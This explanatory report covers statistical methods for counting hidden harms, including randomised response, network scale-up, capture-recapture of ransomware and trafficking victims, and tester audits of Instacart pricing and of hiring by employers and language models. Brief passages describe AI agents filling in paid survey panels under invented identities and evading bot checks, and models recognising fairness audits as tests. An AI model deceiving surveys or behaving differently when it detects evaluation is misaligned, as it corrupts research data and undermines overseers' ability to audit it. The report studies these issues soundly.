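Some offenders will deny what they did even on an anonymous form. Randomised response, a technique statisticians have had since the 1960s, addresses this by adding chance to the answers so that no one can tell from them what any one person has done.

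In one version, each respondent rolls a die that the researcher can't see. On a one, the respondent says yes, whatever the truth. On a six, the respondent says no. On any other number, the respondent answers honestly. A yes then incriminates nobody, because it may just mean a one. But the researcher knows how often a die shows each number, and can subtract the forced answers from the total. If π is the true share of offenders and λ is the share of respondents who say yes, then

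λ = 1/6 + (4/6) × π, and so π = (λ − 1/6) ÷ (4/6).

Suppose 2,000 people take part and 380 say yes. The die will have forced about 333 of those answers, which leaves 47 honest ones. About 1,333 people were answering honestly, so the estimate is 47 ÷ 1,333, or 3.5%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the number of forced answers varies by chance. The 3.5% estimate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 points if the same 2,000 people had answered a direct question honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about ten times as many respondents.

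The estimate also depends on people following the rules. Someone who has never made a sexual deepfake may not want to say yes after rolling a one. If one in twenty of the people who roll a one says no instead, the survey loses about 17 yes answers and the estimate drops from 3.5% to a little over 2%.

Randomised response is worth the trouble when shame or fear keeps people quiet, and it could be used with offenders or with victims who haven't told anyone. It doesn't help count victims who don't know they were harmed, because they will answer no even when the die roll requires a truthful answer.

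### Asking friends and classmates

Criminologists sometimes question third parties about people who can't answer for themselves. Haverkamp mentions a study in which nursing staff reported on the victimisation of people in their care. For sexual deepfakes, these third parties are mostly other teenagers.

Thorn, an American organisation that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,040 people aged 9 to 17 in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers* (2024) reports that 11% knew of friends or classmates who had used AI to make nudes of other students, and another 10% declined to say. The newspaper concluded that between 1 in 9 and 1 in 5 knew of such a case. That range is fair, but it doesn't measure how many students make these images. If one boy in a class of thirty does it and the rest of the class hears about it, the other 29 can all truthfully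 report knowing of someone.

In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and 10% said they personally knew a victim. Only 2% of the young people surveyed admitted making such images. The gap between the 6% and the 2% could mean that each maker has several victims, that makers are less frank than victims, or both.

Some surveys combine respondents and people they know in a single figure, which makes it much harder to use. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that nearly one in five of 1,314 American teenagers had made sexualised AI imagery or knew someone who had. *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) studied Australian adolescents. At least 1 in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before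 turning 18, or had a close friend who had, according to *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a page by Kate Chaney, an Australian member of parliament. If everybody had five close friends and always heard when one was victimised, and victims were spread evenly, that result would require fewer than 1 in 100 to be victims.

The network scale-up method turns such second-hand knowledge into a proper estimate. Researchers ask each respondent how many people they know who belong to the hidden group, and estimate how many people the respondent knows altogether. The second number usually comes from questions about groups of known size. If people know 1.2 nurses on average, and nurses make up 0.4% of the population, the average person knows about 1.2 ÷ 0.004 = 300 people. The size of the hidden group is then

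size of the population × (hidden members whom respondents know ÷ all the people whom respondents know).

In an invented example, 1,000 respondents know 300 people each and report 600 victims among them. That is 0.2% of 300,000 acquaintances, which implies 100,000 victims in a country of 50 million adults.

The estimate depends on people knowing what has happened to their acquaintances, and for intimate harms they often don't. Thorn found that only 34% of young victims of deepfake nudes had told a parent, although 62% of non-victims said they would. Researchers who ran a scale-up survey of parents would therefore have to multiply the result by about three (1 ÷ 0.34) just to count the victims who know. Multiplying can't correct for victims who don't know, because their friends normally haven't heard either.

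The method would be better used to ask about offenders. Hedrih reports that showing off was among the most common motives makers gave in the three-country survey, so classmates may well have been shown images that the girl in them has never heard of. Asking about offenders wouldn't have worked in the Minnesota case, where the man kept the pictures on his own computer.

### Rare harms, refusals and answers written by AI

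When a harm is rare, false reports can outnumber true ones even if few people answer wrongly. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people includes 50 victims, a true rate of 0.5%. If all 50 say yes, but so do 1% of the others because they misread the question, tick the wrong box or answer as a joke, the survey counts about 100 false victims and reports a rate of 1.5%. For a harm that affects half the population, the same error rate would only raise the estimate from 50% to 50.5%.

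It is hard to tell from the results whether joke answers have distorted them. In the three-country survey, people who had shared sexual deepfakes said more often that the pictures showed men (56%) than women (41%), according to Hedrih. That may be true, and would be an important finding. But only about 230 of the 7,231 respondents admitted any of the offences, so a few dozen people answering as a joke could have changed these percentages considerably.

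People who refuse to take part cause a different error. In the ten-country survey, Umbach and colleagues told people the subject at the start and let them leave at any time, as ethics required. The share of qualifying people who finished the questionnaire ranged from 71% in Belgium to 89% in Australia. Belgium also had the lowest rates of reported victimisation, and Australia had the highest. Two countries aren't enough to establish the cause, but this pattern would appear if Belgians with something to report were more likely to leave. Weighting by age, gender and region can't correct for that, because it assumes that the people who left had the same experiences as similar people who stayed.

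Since that survey, AI has become a source of false answers. Online panels usually pay people to complete questionnaires, and an AI agent can now fill one in under an invented identity, at a human pace and with fluent answers to open-ended questions. For the ten-country survey, the polling firm YouGov screened out bots and people who answered too fast, and checked the open-ended answers by hand. A current language model would probably pass at least the speed check and the hand check.

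The size of the error depends on how the agents answer. Suppose they complete 2% of the 7,231 questionnaires in a survey, or about 145. If half of them claim to have made a sexual deepfake, a true rate of 2.2% appears as 3.2%. If all of them deny it, a true rate of 3.2% appears only slightly lower, at 3.1%. Recruiting by telephone, as Gallup does, makes it much harder for one person to enrol hundreds of invented respondents, although a real panel member can still have a chatbot answer the questionnaire.

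## Can overlapping lists reveal victims who are on no list?

A survey can't find victims who noticed nothing, but some of them may be on lists kept by the police, charities, platforms or offenders. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between such lists to estimate how many victims are on none of them. Biologists have long used it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, throw them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake.

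Statisticians have argued for nearly two centuries about whether it works on people. Quetelet, whose constant ratio misled criminologists for so long, recommended a version for population censuses in 1827. He gave it up after a critic questioned its assumptions, according to Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. (Multiple systems estimation is the usual name for capture-recapture with several lists.)

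### Two lists

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to attacks on Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022. In a ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts a company's files and demands money for the key. Victims usually know they were attacked, and the attacks need not involve AI. The study is still a useful model for covert harms because one of its lists comes from the offenders. Many attackers run "leak sites", where they publish the names or data of companies that refuse to pay. The other two lists are police reports and the cases of a large incident-response firm, which helps companies recover from attacks.

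After matching the lists by company name, size and date, the researchers had 477 separate attacks.

| Who recorded the attack | Large companies | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Response firm only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak sites only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and response firm | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak sites | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 1 | 0 | 2 |
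| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total recorded | 57 | 88 | 332 |

Take the large companies, those with more than 250 employees. The police recorded 48 attacks (n₁) and the leak sites 19 (n₂), and 10 attacks were on both lists (m). The police therefore knew about 10 of the 19 companies on the leak sites, or 53%. If they knew about the same share of all N attacks, then

m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N, and so N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 48 × 19 ÷ 10 ≈ 91.

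The three lists together contain 57 attacks, so about 34 would be on none of them.

The formula works only under certain conditions. Both lists must cover the same population over the same period, so Meurs and colleagues dropped attacks on foreign companies, which could not report to the Dutch police. The matching must also be accurate. If a misspelt name had hidden one of the ten matches, the estimate would have been 101 instead of 91. Most importantly, the lists must be independent, meaning that appearing on one list makes an attack no more or less likely to appear on the other.

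The police and response-firm lists clearly fail that last condition. The firm handled 11 of the attacks on large companies, and the police knew about 10 of those 11. The formula gives 48 × 11 ÷ 10 ≈ 53 attacks in total, which is impossible because the lists already contain 57. Perhaps the firm encourages its clients to go to the police, or companies that can afford such a firm are also more likely to report. Either would increase the overlap and make the lists look more complete than they are. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) note that the estimate is too low whenever being on one list makes a victim more likely to be on another.

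Dependence can also make the estimate too high. A company that pays the ransom may stay off the leak sites, so if the response firm's clients paid more often than other victims, the firm's client list and the leak sites would share too few names.

### Three lists

With a third list, an analyst can allow for some of this dependence. The usual tool is a log-linear model, which describes the expected number of attacks in each row of the table as a sum of terms on a logarithmic scale:

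log(expected number) = u + P + I + L + PI + PL + IL.

P, I and L reflect how many attacks the police, the incident-response firm and the leak sites each record. PI, PL and IL reflect how much more or less often an attack appears on both lists in a pair than it would by chance. Each of these terms applies only to attacks on the list or pair of lists it names. For an attack on no list, only u remains, so the expected number of unseen attacks is eᵘ.

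The table gives seven counts for each size of company, just enough to work out seven terms. Solving the equations gives

unseen = (all three × police only × firm only × leak sites only) ÷ (police and firm × police and leak sites × firm and leak sites).

For large companies the estimate is zero, because every case the firm had was also on another list. For medium-sized companies the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. For small companies the estimate is about 33,000. The fully flexible model is useless on counts this small, so Meurs and colleagues fitted simpler models to all three sizes at once. They chose one with a link between the police and the firm, a link between the firm and the leak sites that could vary with company size, and no direct link between the police and the leak sites.

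Using this model, they estimate that there were 81 unseen attacks on large companies in addition to the 57 recorded ones, for a total of 138. They estimate totals of 219 for medium-sized companies and 2,705 for small ones, but call the last figure unreliable.

These totals appear to count the recorded attacks twice. Meurs and colleagues also tried a model that leaves out the link between the police and the firm, and anyone can check its result by merging the firm's cases and the leak sites into one list and using the two-list formula. For large companies, the police recorded 48 attacks and the merged list has 27, with 18 on both, so the estimated total is 48 × 27 ÷ 18 = 72. Meurs and colleagues also give 72 for this model, but they treat such figures as the number of unseen attacks. Their figures for medium and small companies, 111 and 1,182, match the hand-calculated totals too. Fitting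 their preferred model to the published counts gives about 24 unseen attacks on large companies, and adding the 57 recorded attacks brings the total to about 81.

The total is therefore 81, and 138 is too high by the 57 attacks already on record. Meurs and colleagues' main finding is that their sources had picked up 41% of the attacks on large companies, but under their own model the share is about 70%.

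### One more link

The estimates also depend heavily on which links the analyst includes. The figures below are totals, for the reason just given.

| Model | Large | Medium | Small | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 81 | 131 | 2,373 | 1,572.6 | 1,638.2 |
| With a link between police and leak sites | 169 | 274 | 11,978 | 1,570.9 | 1,640.7 |

Adding a single term to the model doubles the estimate for large companies and multiplies the estimate for small companies by five. AIC and BIC are two standard scores for choosing between models, and lower is better. Both fall as the fit to the data improves and rise with each extra term, by 2 points for AIC and about 6 for BIC in a sample of this size. The added term improves the fit by about 3.7 points, so including it gives a better AIC but a worse BIC. Neither score measures how well a model predicts the attacks that nobody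 recorded.

That choice is based on very little information. Estimating the link between the police and the leak sites requires attacks that both the firm and the leak sites recorded, and there were only 12 of those across all company sizes. Meurs and colleagues attribute the instability to the small companies, since without them the estimates for large and medium-sized companies were 81 and 130. This is somewhat reassuring, but leaving out the small companies also removes 7 of the 12 attacks.

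### The comparison with a business survey

Statistics Netherlands surveys a random sample of companies about cyberattacks every year. Among large companies, 4.0% reported a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022, an average of about 3.2%. Meurs and colleagues estimate the risk at 1.3% a year, but they consider the two sources consistent because both survey rates fall within their confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.7%.

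However, that interval covers four years, while the survey's rates are annual. The study's figures imply roughly 2,600 large companies, so the corrected total of 81 attacks works out to 3.1% over four years, or 0.8% a year, a quarter of the survey's average. Even if all 81 attacks had happened in 2021 and 2022, the rate would be about 1.6% a year. The gap is wider for medium-sized companies, at 0.3% a year compared with 1.9% in the survey.

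The survey's figure may be too high because, as Meurs and colleagues point out, it may include attempted attacks and companies that suffered only because a supplier was attacked, both of which they excluded. But all three lists could equally be missing companies that restored their files from a backup, called nobody and never appeared on a leak site. A manager at such a company could still tell an interviewer about the attack. Comparing the lists with a survey is useful here because it gives a reason to doubt the estimate.

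### Counting trafficking victims

The best-known estimate of hidden victims made in this way is of modern slavery in Britain, which Silverman produced for the government and describes in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). In 2013, local authorities, charities, police forces, government bodies, the National Crime Agency and members of the public had between them identified 2,744 potential victims. Few of these people were on more than one list, and Silverman used the pattern of overlap to estimate that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 in all. The government published the figure as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

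Australian researchers then estimated, in *Estimating the dark figure of human trafficking and slavery victimisation in Australia*, that there were between 1,300 and 1,900 victims in 2015–16 and 2016–17, and that about four went undetected for each one detected. That ratio looks a little high, because the version of the data that Binette and Steorts analysed has 414 known victims, which would mean two to four undetected victims for each known one.

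In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) criticized the British figure partly because Silverman had used the data to decide which links between lists to include, then calculated a confidence interval as if he had known the right links in advance. To test the effect, they generated 10,000 artificial datasets that resembled the British one but had a known number of unseen victims. A 95% interval should contain the true number in about 95% of such datasets, but Silverman's procedure produced one that did in only 39.1%. On average, it overestimated the number of unseen victims by nearly half.

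The second objection was that Silverman had assumed there were no links among three lists at once. When Whitehead and colleagues allowed for such links and used another standard procedure for choosing the model's terms, the estimate fell from 11,313 to 5,552, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap. They found a similar gap between two published estimates for the Netherlands in the same year, 17,812 and 7,840.

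Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in a letter, *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. They argued, among other things, that the artificial data should have come from a model that left out the links the British analysis had found insignificant. The critics replied in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020) that a sound method has to work whatever the truth is. They accepted that a newer way of calculating the interval, by resampling the data, was promising. It widened the British range to between 9,300 and 14,300, but didn't deal with links among three lists.

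Silverman himself had found that merging the two smallest Dutch lists, which should make little difference, raised one standard procedure's estimate from 60,300 victims to 146,000. His solution was a Bayesian method that starts from the expectation that links between lists are weak and keeps only those for which the data provide good evidence. It gave about 12,300 victims for Britain, with a range of 11,000 to 14,000, and was more stable on the datasets he tried. But it still assumes that there are no links among three lists, and Whitehead and colleagues note that no amount of data can change an assumption the analyst treats as certain.

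Binette and Steorts tried to settle the matter by testing the method where the answer is known. They treated the 94 people on the British local authorities' list as if they were the whole population. Of these, 40 were also on other lists, and they checked whether they could estimate the total of 94 from the overlaps among those other lists. They repeated this with other lists and countries. The best of the methods they compared did well. Its estimates were typically about 15% too low, and its 95% intervals contained the true number about 90% of the time.

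They call these results highly encouraging, but acknowledge that everyone in the test was on an official list, so it can't show how well the method works for people who are very hard to find. They also found that a tiny change in how much evidence the analyst required before including a link widened the British interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. And they calculated that if some victims are moderately easier to find than others, estimates can be half the true number, and adding lists beyond the third hardly helps.

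In March 2020 the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended not repeating the method, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the statistical model. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommends using it again, as the cheapest and least biased option for the country as a whole. The Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman worked when he published his 2019 paper, wrote that review. The review warns, however, that the Home Office now merges repeated referrals of the same person into one record, which removes the overlap the method needs.

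Whitehead and colleagues prefer to track the number of known victims and allow for changes in detection. This avoids a false impression of precision, but, as with incident databases, the count can change because the detection rate changes, even if the number of victims doesn't. Referrals to the British system for potential victims rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024. According to the Commissioner's review, there may be more victims, the authorities may have become better at finding them, or both.

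### The identifying assumption

More data of the same kind would not have settled this dispute. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain why in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. The lists contain information only about people who are on at least one of them. To estimate how many people are on none, an analyst must make what they call an identifying assumption about how the two groups are related, and the data can't test it. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give totals that differ by any amount.

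The large Dutch companies provide a simple example. The police recorded 38 attacks that were not on the leak sites, the leak sites had 9 that the police did not know about, and 10 were on both. The number on neither list is

θ × 38 × 9 ÷ 10,

where θ is an odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two lists are linked. If they are independent, θ is 1, there are 34 unseen attacks and the total is 91. If being on one list doubles the odds of being on the other, θ is 2 and the total is 125. If it halves them, the total is 74. The 57 recorded attacks fit all three totals equally well, so an analyst has to choose θ from what she knows about how the police and the attackers work.

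With three lists, analysts usually assume that the link between any two is equally strong among people on the third list and people not on it. This assumption is weaker than independence but harder to judge. With four or more lists, the assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and few people could say whether it is plausible for a particular set of victims.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much the choice of assumption matters, using four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together name 4,400 people. The usual assumption gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths. They preferred to assume only that two of the lists, both based on interviews with refugees, were independent, because the two organisations had worked in similar areas and had made no overt effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. That assumption gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths. A moderate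 link between the two lists (θ of about 1.4) would raise it to almost 13,000.

They advise justifying the assumption from the way the lists were compiled, showing how the estimate changes if the assumption is wrong, and giving no estimate if no assumption can be justified. The British trafficking figure would probably have caused less trouble if it had come with a range of totals under different assumptions.

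### Victims with no chance of being listed

Even a well-justified assumption can't make the method count people who could never appear on any list. Binette and Steorts formally assume that everyone has a nonzero chance of appearing on a list, so anyone with no chance is outside the population the method estimates.

Suppose acquaintances have made sexual deepfakes of 10,000 women in some country, and 1,000 of the women know. Some of those who know go to the police, and some call a helpline. If each of these lists independently contains a fifth of the women who know, there are 200 women on each and 40 on both, and the estimated total is 200 × 200 ÷ 40 = 1,000. That is the correct number of women who know, but it leaves out the 9,000 who don't. The lists would be the same if there were no women who didn't know, or 90,000 of them. Combining lists of complaints can therefore measure much of the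 relative dark figure, but not the absolute one.

A small chance of being listed doesn't improve the estimate much. If each of the 9,000 had a 1% chance of appearing on each list, perhaps because a friend recognised her and reported it, each list would grow to 290 names, with about 41 in common. The estimate would rise to only about 2,050, because almost all the shared names would still belong to women who know.

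The estimate is much better if a victim's chance of being on one of the two lists doesn't depend on whether she knows. Suppose the police seize computers in unrelated cases, such as tax fraud, and find deepfakes of 2% of the 10,000 women. That list also has 200 names. About 20 of those women know, and a fifth of them, or 4, will also be on the list of police complaints. The estimate is now 200 × 200 ÷ 4 = 10,000, which is the correct total even though 9,000 of the women could never have been on the complaints list. The two-list formula works if only one of the lists is equally likely to include every victim.

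In practice, this result is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With an overlap of 3 women instead of 4, the estimate would be about 13,300, and with 5 it would be 8,000. The estimate also depends on why the police seized the computers. If they did so because victims had complained, the women who knew would be far more likely to be on both lists, and the estimate would fall back towards 1,000.

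### Lists that don't need the victim

Anyone who wants to count unaware victims should therefore look first for lists compiled by someone other than the victims. Leak sites are one example, because the attackers decide who appears on them. But these sites don't give a random sample. Meurs and colleagues note that attackers may withhold the names of companies that paid, and may prefer well-known victims to boost their own reputation. The researchers also mention negotiation pages, records of bitcoin payments and the market in stolen access to company networks as possible sources, though they used none of them.

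For sexual deepfakes, seized files are probably the most valuable source, since they can include images that the maker never showed to anyone. In the Minnesota case, a search of the man's computer could have found the pictures when nothing else would. Research crawls, which use software to systematically collect material from websites and public channels, don't depend on the victim either, but they find only what somebody has posted. Takedown logs, the records that platforms keep of material they remove, need to be split before use to separate removals requested by victims, which depend on the victim knowing about the material, from those triggered by automatic scans.

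These lists can depend on one another even when none depends on the victim. A crawler and a platform's scanner may both find the most popular images first, which would make their overlap too large and the estimate too low. If a platform deletes images before the crawler arrives, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. An analyst would need to know when and how each list was compiled, and should report how the estimated total changes if the lists are moderately linked.

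Matching is harder for images than for companies. A digital fingerprint can show that two files are the same picture, but a woman may appear in one picture on a seized laptop and a different one on a website. Linking the two to her would require a name or a comparison of faces, and building a database of victims' faces would itself be a serious intrusion. Trafficking researchers face a similar problem. Silverman describes their usual arrangement, in which a trusted person matches the records and gives the statistician only the counts. An arrangement like this should be possible for deepfakes if the police and the platforms agree to it.

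Researchers can also estimate the number of offenders from a single list if it records how often each of them was caught. *Capture recapture to estimate criminal populations* (Heijden, Cruyff and Böhning, 2014) describes this approach, using perpetrators of domestic violence in Dutch police records as an example. In the simplest version, everyone has the same chance of being caught at any time, and the number never caught is about f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂), where f₁ is the number of people caught once and f₂ is the number caught twice. If a platform caught 900 accounts making sexual deepfakes once and 90 accounts twice, about 900² ÷ 180 = 4,500 would have escaped. The calculation fails if the platform bans accounts after the first offence, because then hardly anybody can be caught twice. It also leaves out people who run the software on their own computers, because the platform cannot catch them.

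AI incident databases are a poor choice for this method, even though there are several and they overlap, because they draw mostly on the news. Suppose newspapers report 100 out of 10,000 harms, and two databases each independently include 60 of those 100. About 36 harms will be in both, so the estimate will be 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, the number of harms that newspapers reported. In reality, the databases probably tend to include the same prominent stories, which would make the estimate even lower.

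## Can testers find unequal treatment that no customer or applicant can see?

A shopper who sees eggs for $4.79 on a grocery app can't tell that the app is offering another shopper the same eggs for $3.99. The price doesn't look wrong, so she has no reason to complain or mention it in a survey, and she will probably never be counted as a victim. The unequal treatment becomes visible only when somebody compares the two shoppers' prices.

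A tester audit makes that comparison deliberately. Researchers send matched people or accounts to a system and record how it treats each one. To check only whether treatment differs, researchers can have the testers ask for the same thing at the same time. Finding out why it differs is harder, because the testers must be alike in everything except one characteristic, such as race, or otherwise differ only at random, and the researchers must repeat the comparison often enough to rule out chance.

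### The Instacart test

Instacart is an American app for ordering groceries from local stores. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers experiment with prices. Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025). Groundwork, a think tank, ran the report's test with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union.

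In September 2025, 437 volunteers submitted prices from five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. In four, volunteers joined a video call, and researchers helped them fill a cart with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store. In the fifth, they met in a conference room. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing. The researchers could use only 193 of the submissions, because many of the others lacked some items or showed the wrong product, size or store.

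Testers saw more than one price for 74% of the items tested. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Most testers fell into groups whose members all saw the same price for every item. Prices for whole baskets varied less than prices for single items, partly because a tester who saw a high price for one product could see a low price for another.

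| Store | Cheapest basket | Dearest basket | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| A second Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The advertised discounts also differed. Everyone at one Washington store saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some shoppers would have thought they were saving 60 cents and others 30.

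The volunteers were not representative of Americans, but two people who see different prices for the same eggs at the same moment are enough to show that prices differed. The conference-room test gave much the same results as the video calls, so the testers' locations can't explain the differences.

### Where the $1,200 comes from

The most quoted figure from the study is that these price differences could cost a household $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative started from Instacart's own estimate that a household of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries, and multiplied it by the average gap between baskets, which it put at about 7%:

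$17,424 × 0.07 ≈ $1,220.

(The gaps in the table average 6.3%, which would give about $1,100.)

That gap is between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so the $1,200 is how much more a household would spend in a year if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. The report's summary fairly calls this a "cost swing", but elsewhere the report says that a household exposed to average fluctuations would spend that much extra. This would be true only if the same household were always in the most expensive group.

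The totals at the North Canton store suggest what an average shopper would pay. Nearly 63% of testers there saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average basket was about 2% above the cheapest, which would add roughly $315 to $365 a year for the same household. This estimate may still be too high, because everyone might have paid a price somewhere in the middle without the experiments.

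The calculation also assumes that the family buys all its groceries through Instacart, that its stores test prices all year, and that the gaps for about 20 chosen products apply to everything else. Instacart objected in *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart* that the researchers had picked an atypical basket and extrapolated from short, random tests to a full year. Instacart is right about the extrapolation, because the testers measured price gaps on a particular day well but had almost no evidence about annual costs.

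*Same Cart Different Price*, a set of slides that Gardner and Gedye (2026) presented to a United Nations working group, gives 92% as the share of shoppers who paid more than the lowest price. In the original report, that figure applies only to Seattle, where Quartz put the number of testers at 39, so the remaining 8% were about three people. In Saint Paul, roughly a quarter of testers got the lowest total.

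### Were the prices personal?

Instacart said it assigned shoppers to price tests at random, without using personal or demographic data. The investigators had some reason to doubt this because the company's patents describe grouping customers by traits such as income and purchase history. According to Gardner and Gedye, Instacart replied that the patents used "overly broad language to preserve optionality".

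The investigators also checked their data for personal pricing by comparing prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart. They found only small differences that could easily be chance. But they had no shopping histories for the Safeway testers, and with fewer than 200 people spread over five stores, they could have detected only a large effect. The study showed that people saw different prices, but not that Instacart tailored those prices to each person. The results are consistent with random assignment, though mild personal targeting could also have produced them.

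On 22 December 2025, two weeks after the findings came out, Instacart announced in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* (2025) that it was ending the tests immediately. Retailers and food brands may still test different promotions on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart had offered price testing since 2023 but wouldn't say how many customers it had affected.

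Probably only company records can establish how the prices were set. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Target, to explain how they set prices and what data they use (James, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, 2026). The answer could matter legally because in August the commission proposed that hiding the use of personal data to set a price may be unfair or deceptive where customers don't expect it (House Oversight Committee, *Letter to FTC Ferguson 9.9.2026*, 2026).

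### Invented job applicants

Researchers can use fictitious people to test whether a single characteristic changes how someone is treated. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, the model for such audits, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. They aimed to sample 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent most of the jobs four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers assigned the names, and nearly everything else on the applications, at random, so other differences between the two groups should average out.

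Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other characteristics. No applicant could have noticed it from their own experience, because about three quarters of those with white names heard nothing either.

Men and women were about equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kline and colleagues also identified 23 companies that probably discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag only about one company in twenty. They estimate that those 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gaps varied little with the outside software that ran a company's hiring website, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause most of the differences between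 companies.

### Auditing language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) have since applied this design to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical apart from the name, and the model had to decide whether to offer each candidate a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap among human employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

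*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five models on twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, which varied in gender and ethnic group but not in work history, education or skills. All five models suggested higher average salaries for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. However, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the female ones had words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test that used the same words for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert, so much of the original gap came from the descriptions.

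Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question explains such disagreements. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, which had to rate applicants, accept or reject them, or rank them. None of 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. They also planted artificial biases to test their method. It recovered a large one almost exactly, at 0.48 standard deviations instead of 0.50, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The result is therefore good evidence against a large bias in these tests, but they could have missed a small one. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any name did, or more.

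AI models may also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applicants who differed only in race, the models always tied them. The models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked afterwards what it was for. But they also always tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. The researchers then disguised the audit by mixing stronger and weaker applications. The models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no detectable bias.

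Testers may find more unequal treatment in a more realistic setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as "accept only the top 10% of candidates" to their prompts. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models but minimal prompts, so their result can't rule out a similar effect in an employer's system.

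All of these audits tested models rather than the products employers buy, which may add their own instructions, data and cut-off scores. New York City requires bias audits of the hiring tools themselves, but the requirement helps only if officials check that employers comply.

### How many tests are enough?

Small differences take a surprisingly large number of tests to detect. If the true contact rates of two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of applications needed from each group is about

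n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For the contact rates that Kline and colleagues found,

n = 7.84 × (0.188 + 0.177) ÷ 0.021² ≈ 6,500,

or 13,000 applications in total. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number. The researchers aimed for about 500 applications of each kind per company, which by this formula would reliably reveal only a gap of about 7.6 points at a single company. They could still identify 23 companies, partly because some had large gaps and partly because they used the results from all 108 to judge each one.

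Audits of language models can be much smaller, because a model usually gives the same answer to both members of a pair. Only pairs with different answers provide information about the gap, and the number of pairs needed is about

n = 7.84 × D ÷ d²,

where D is the share of pairs with different answers and d is the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs, so about 1,000 pairs would be enough to find a gap of 2.1 points.

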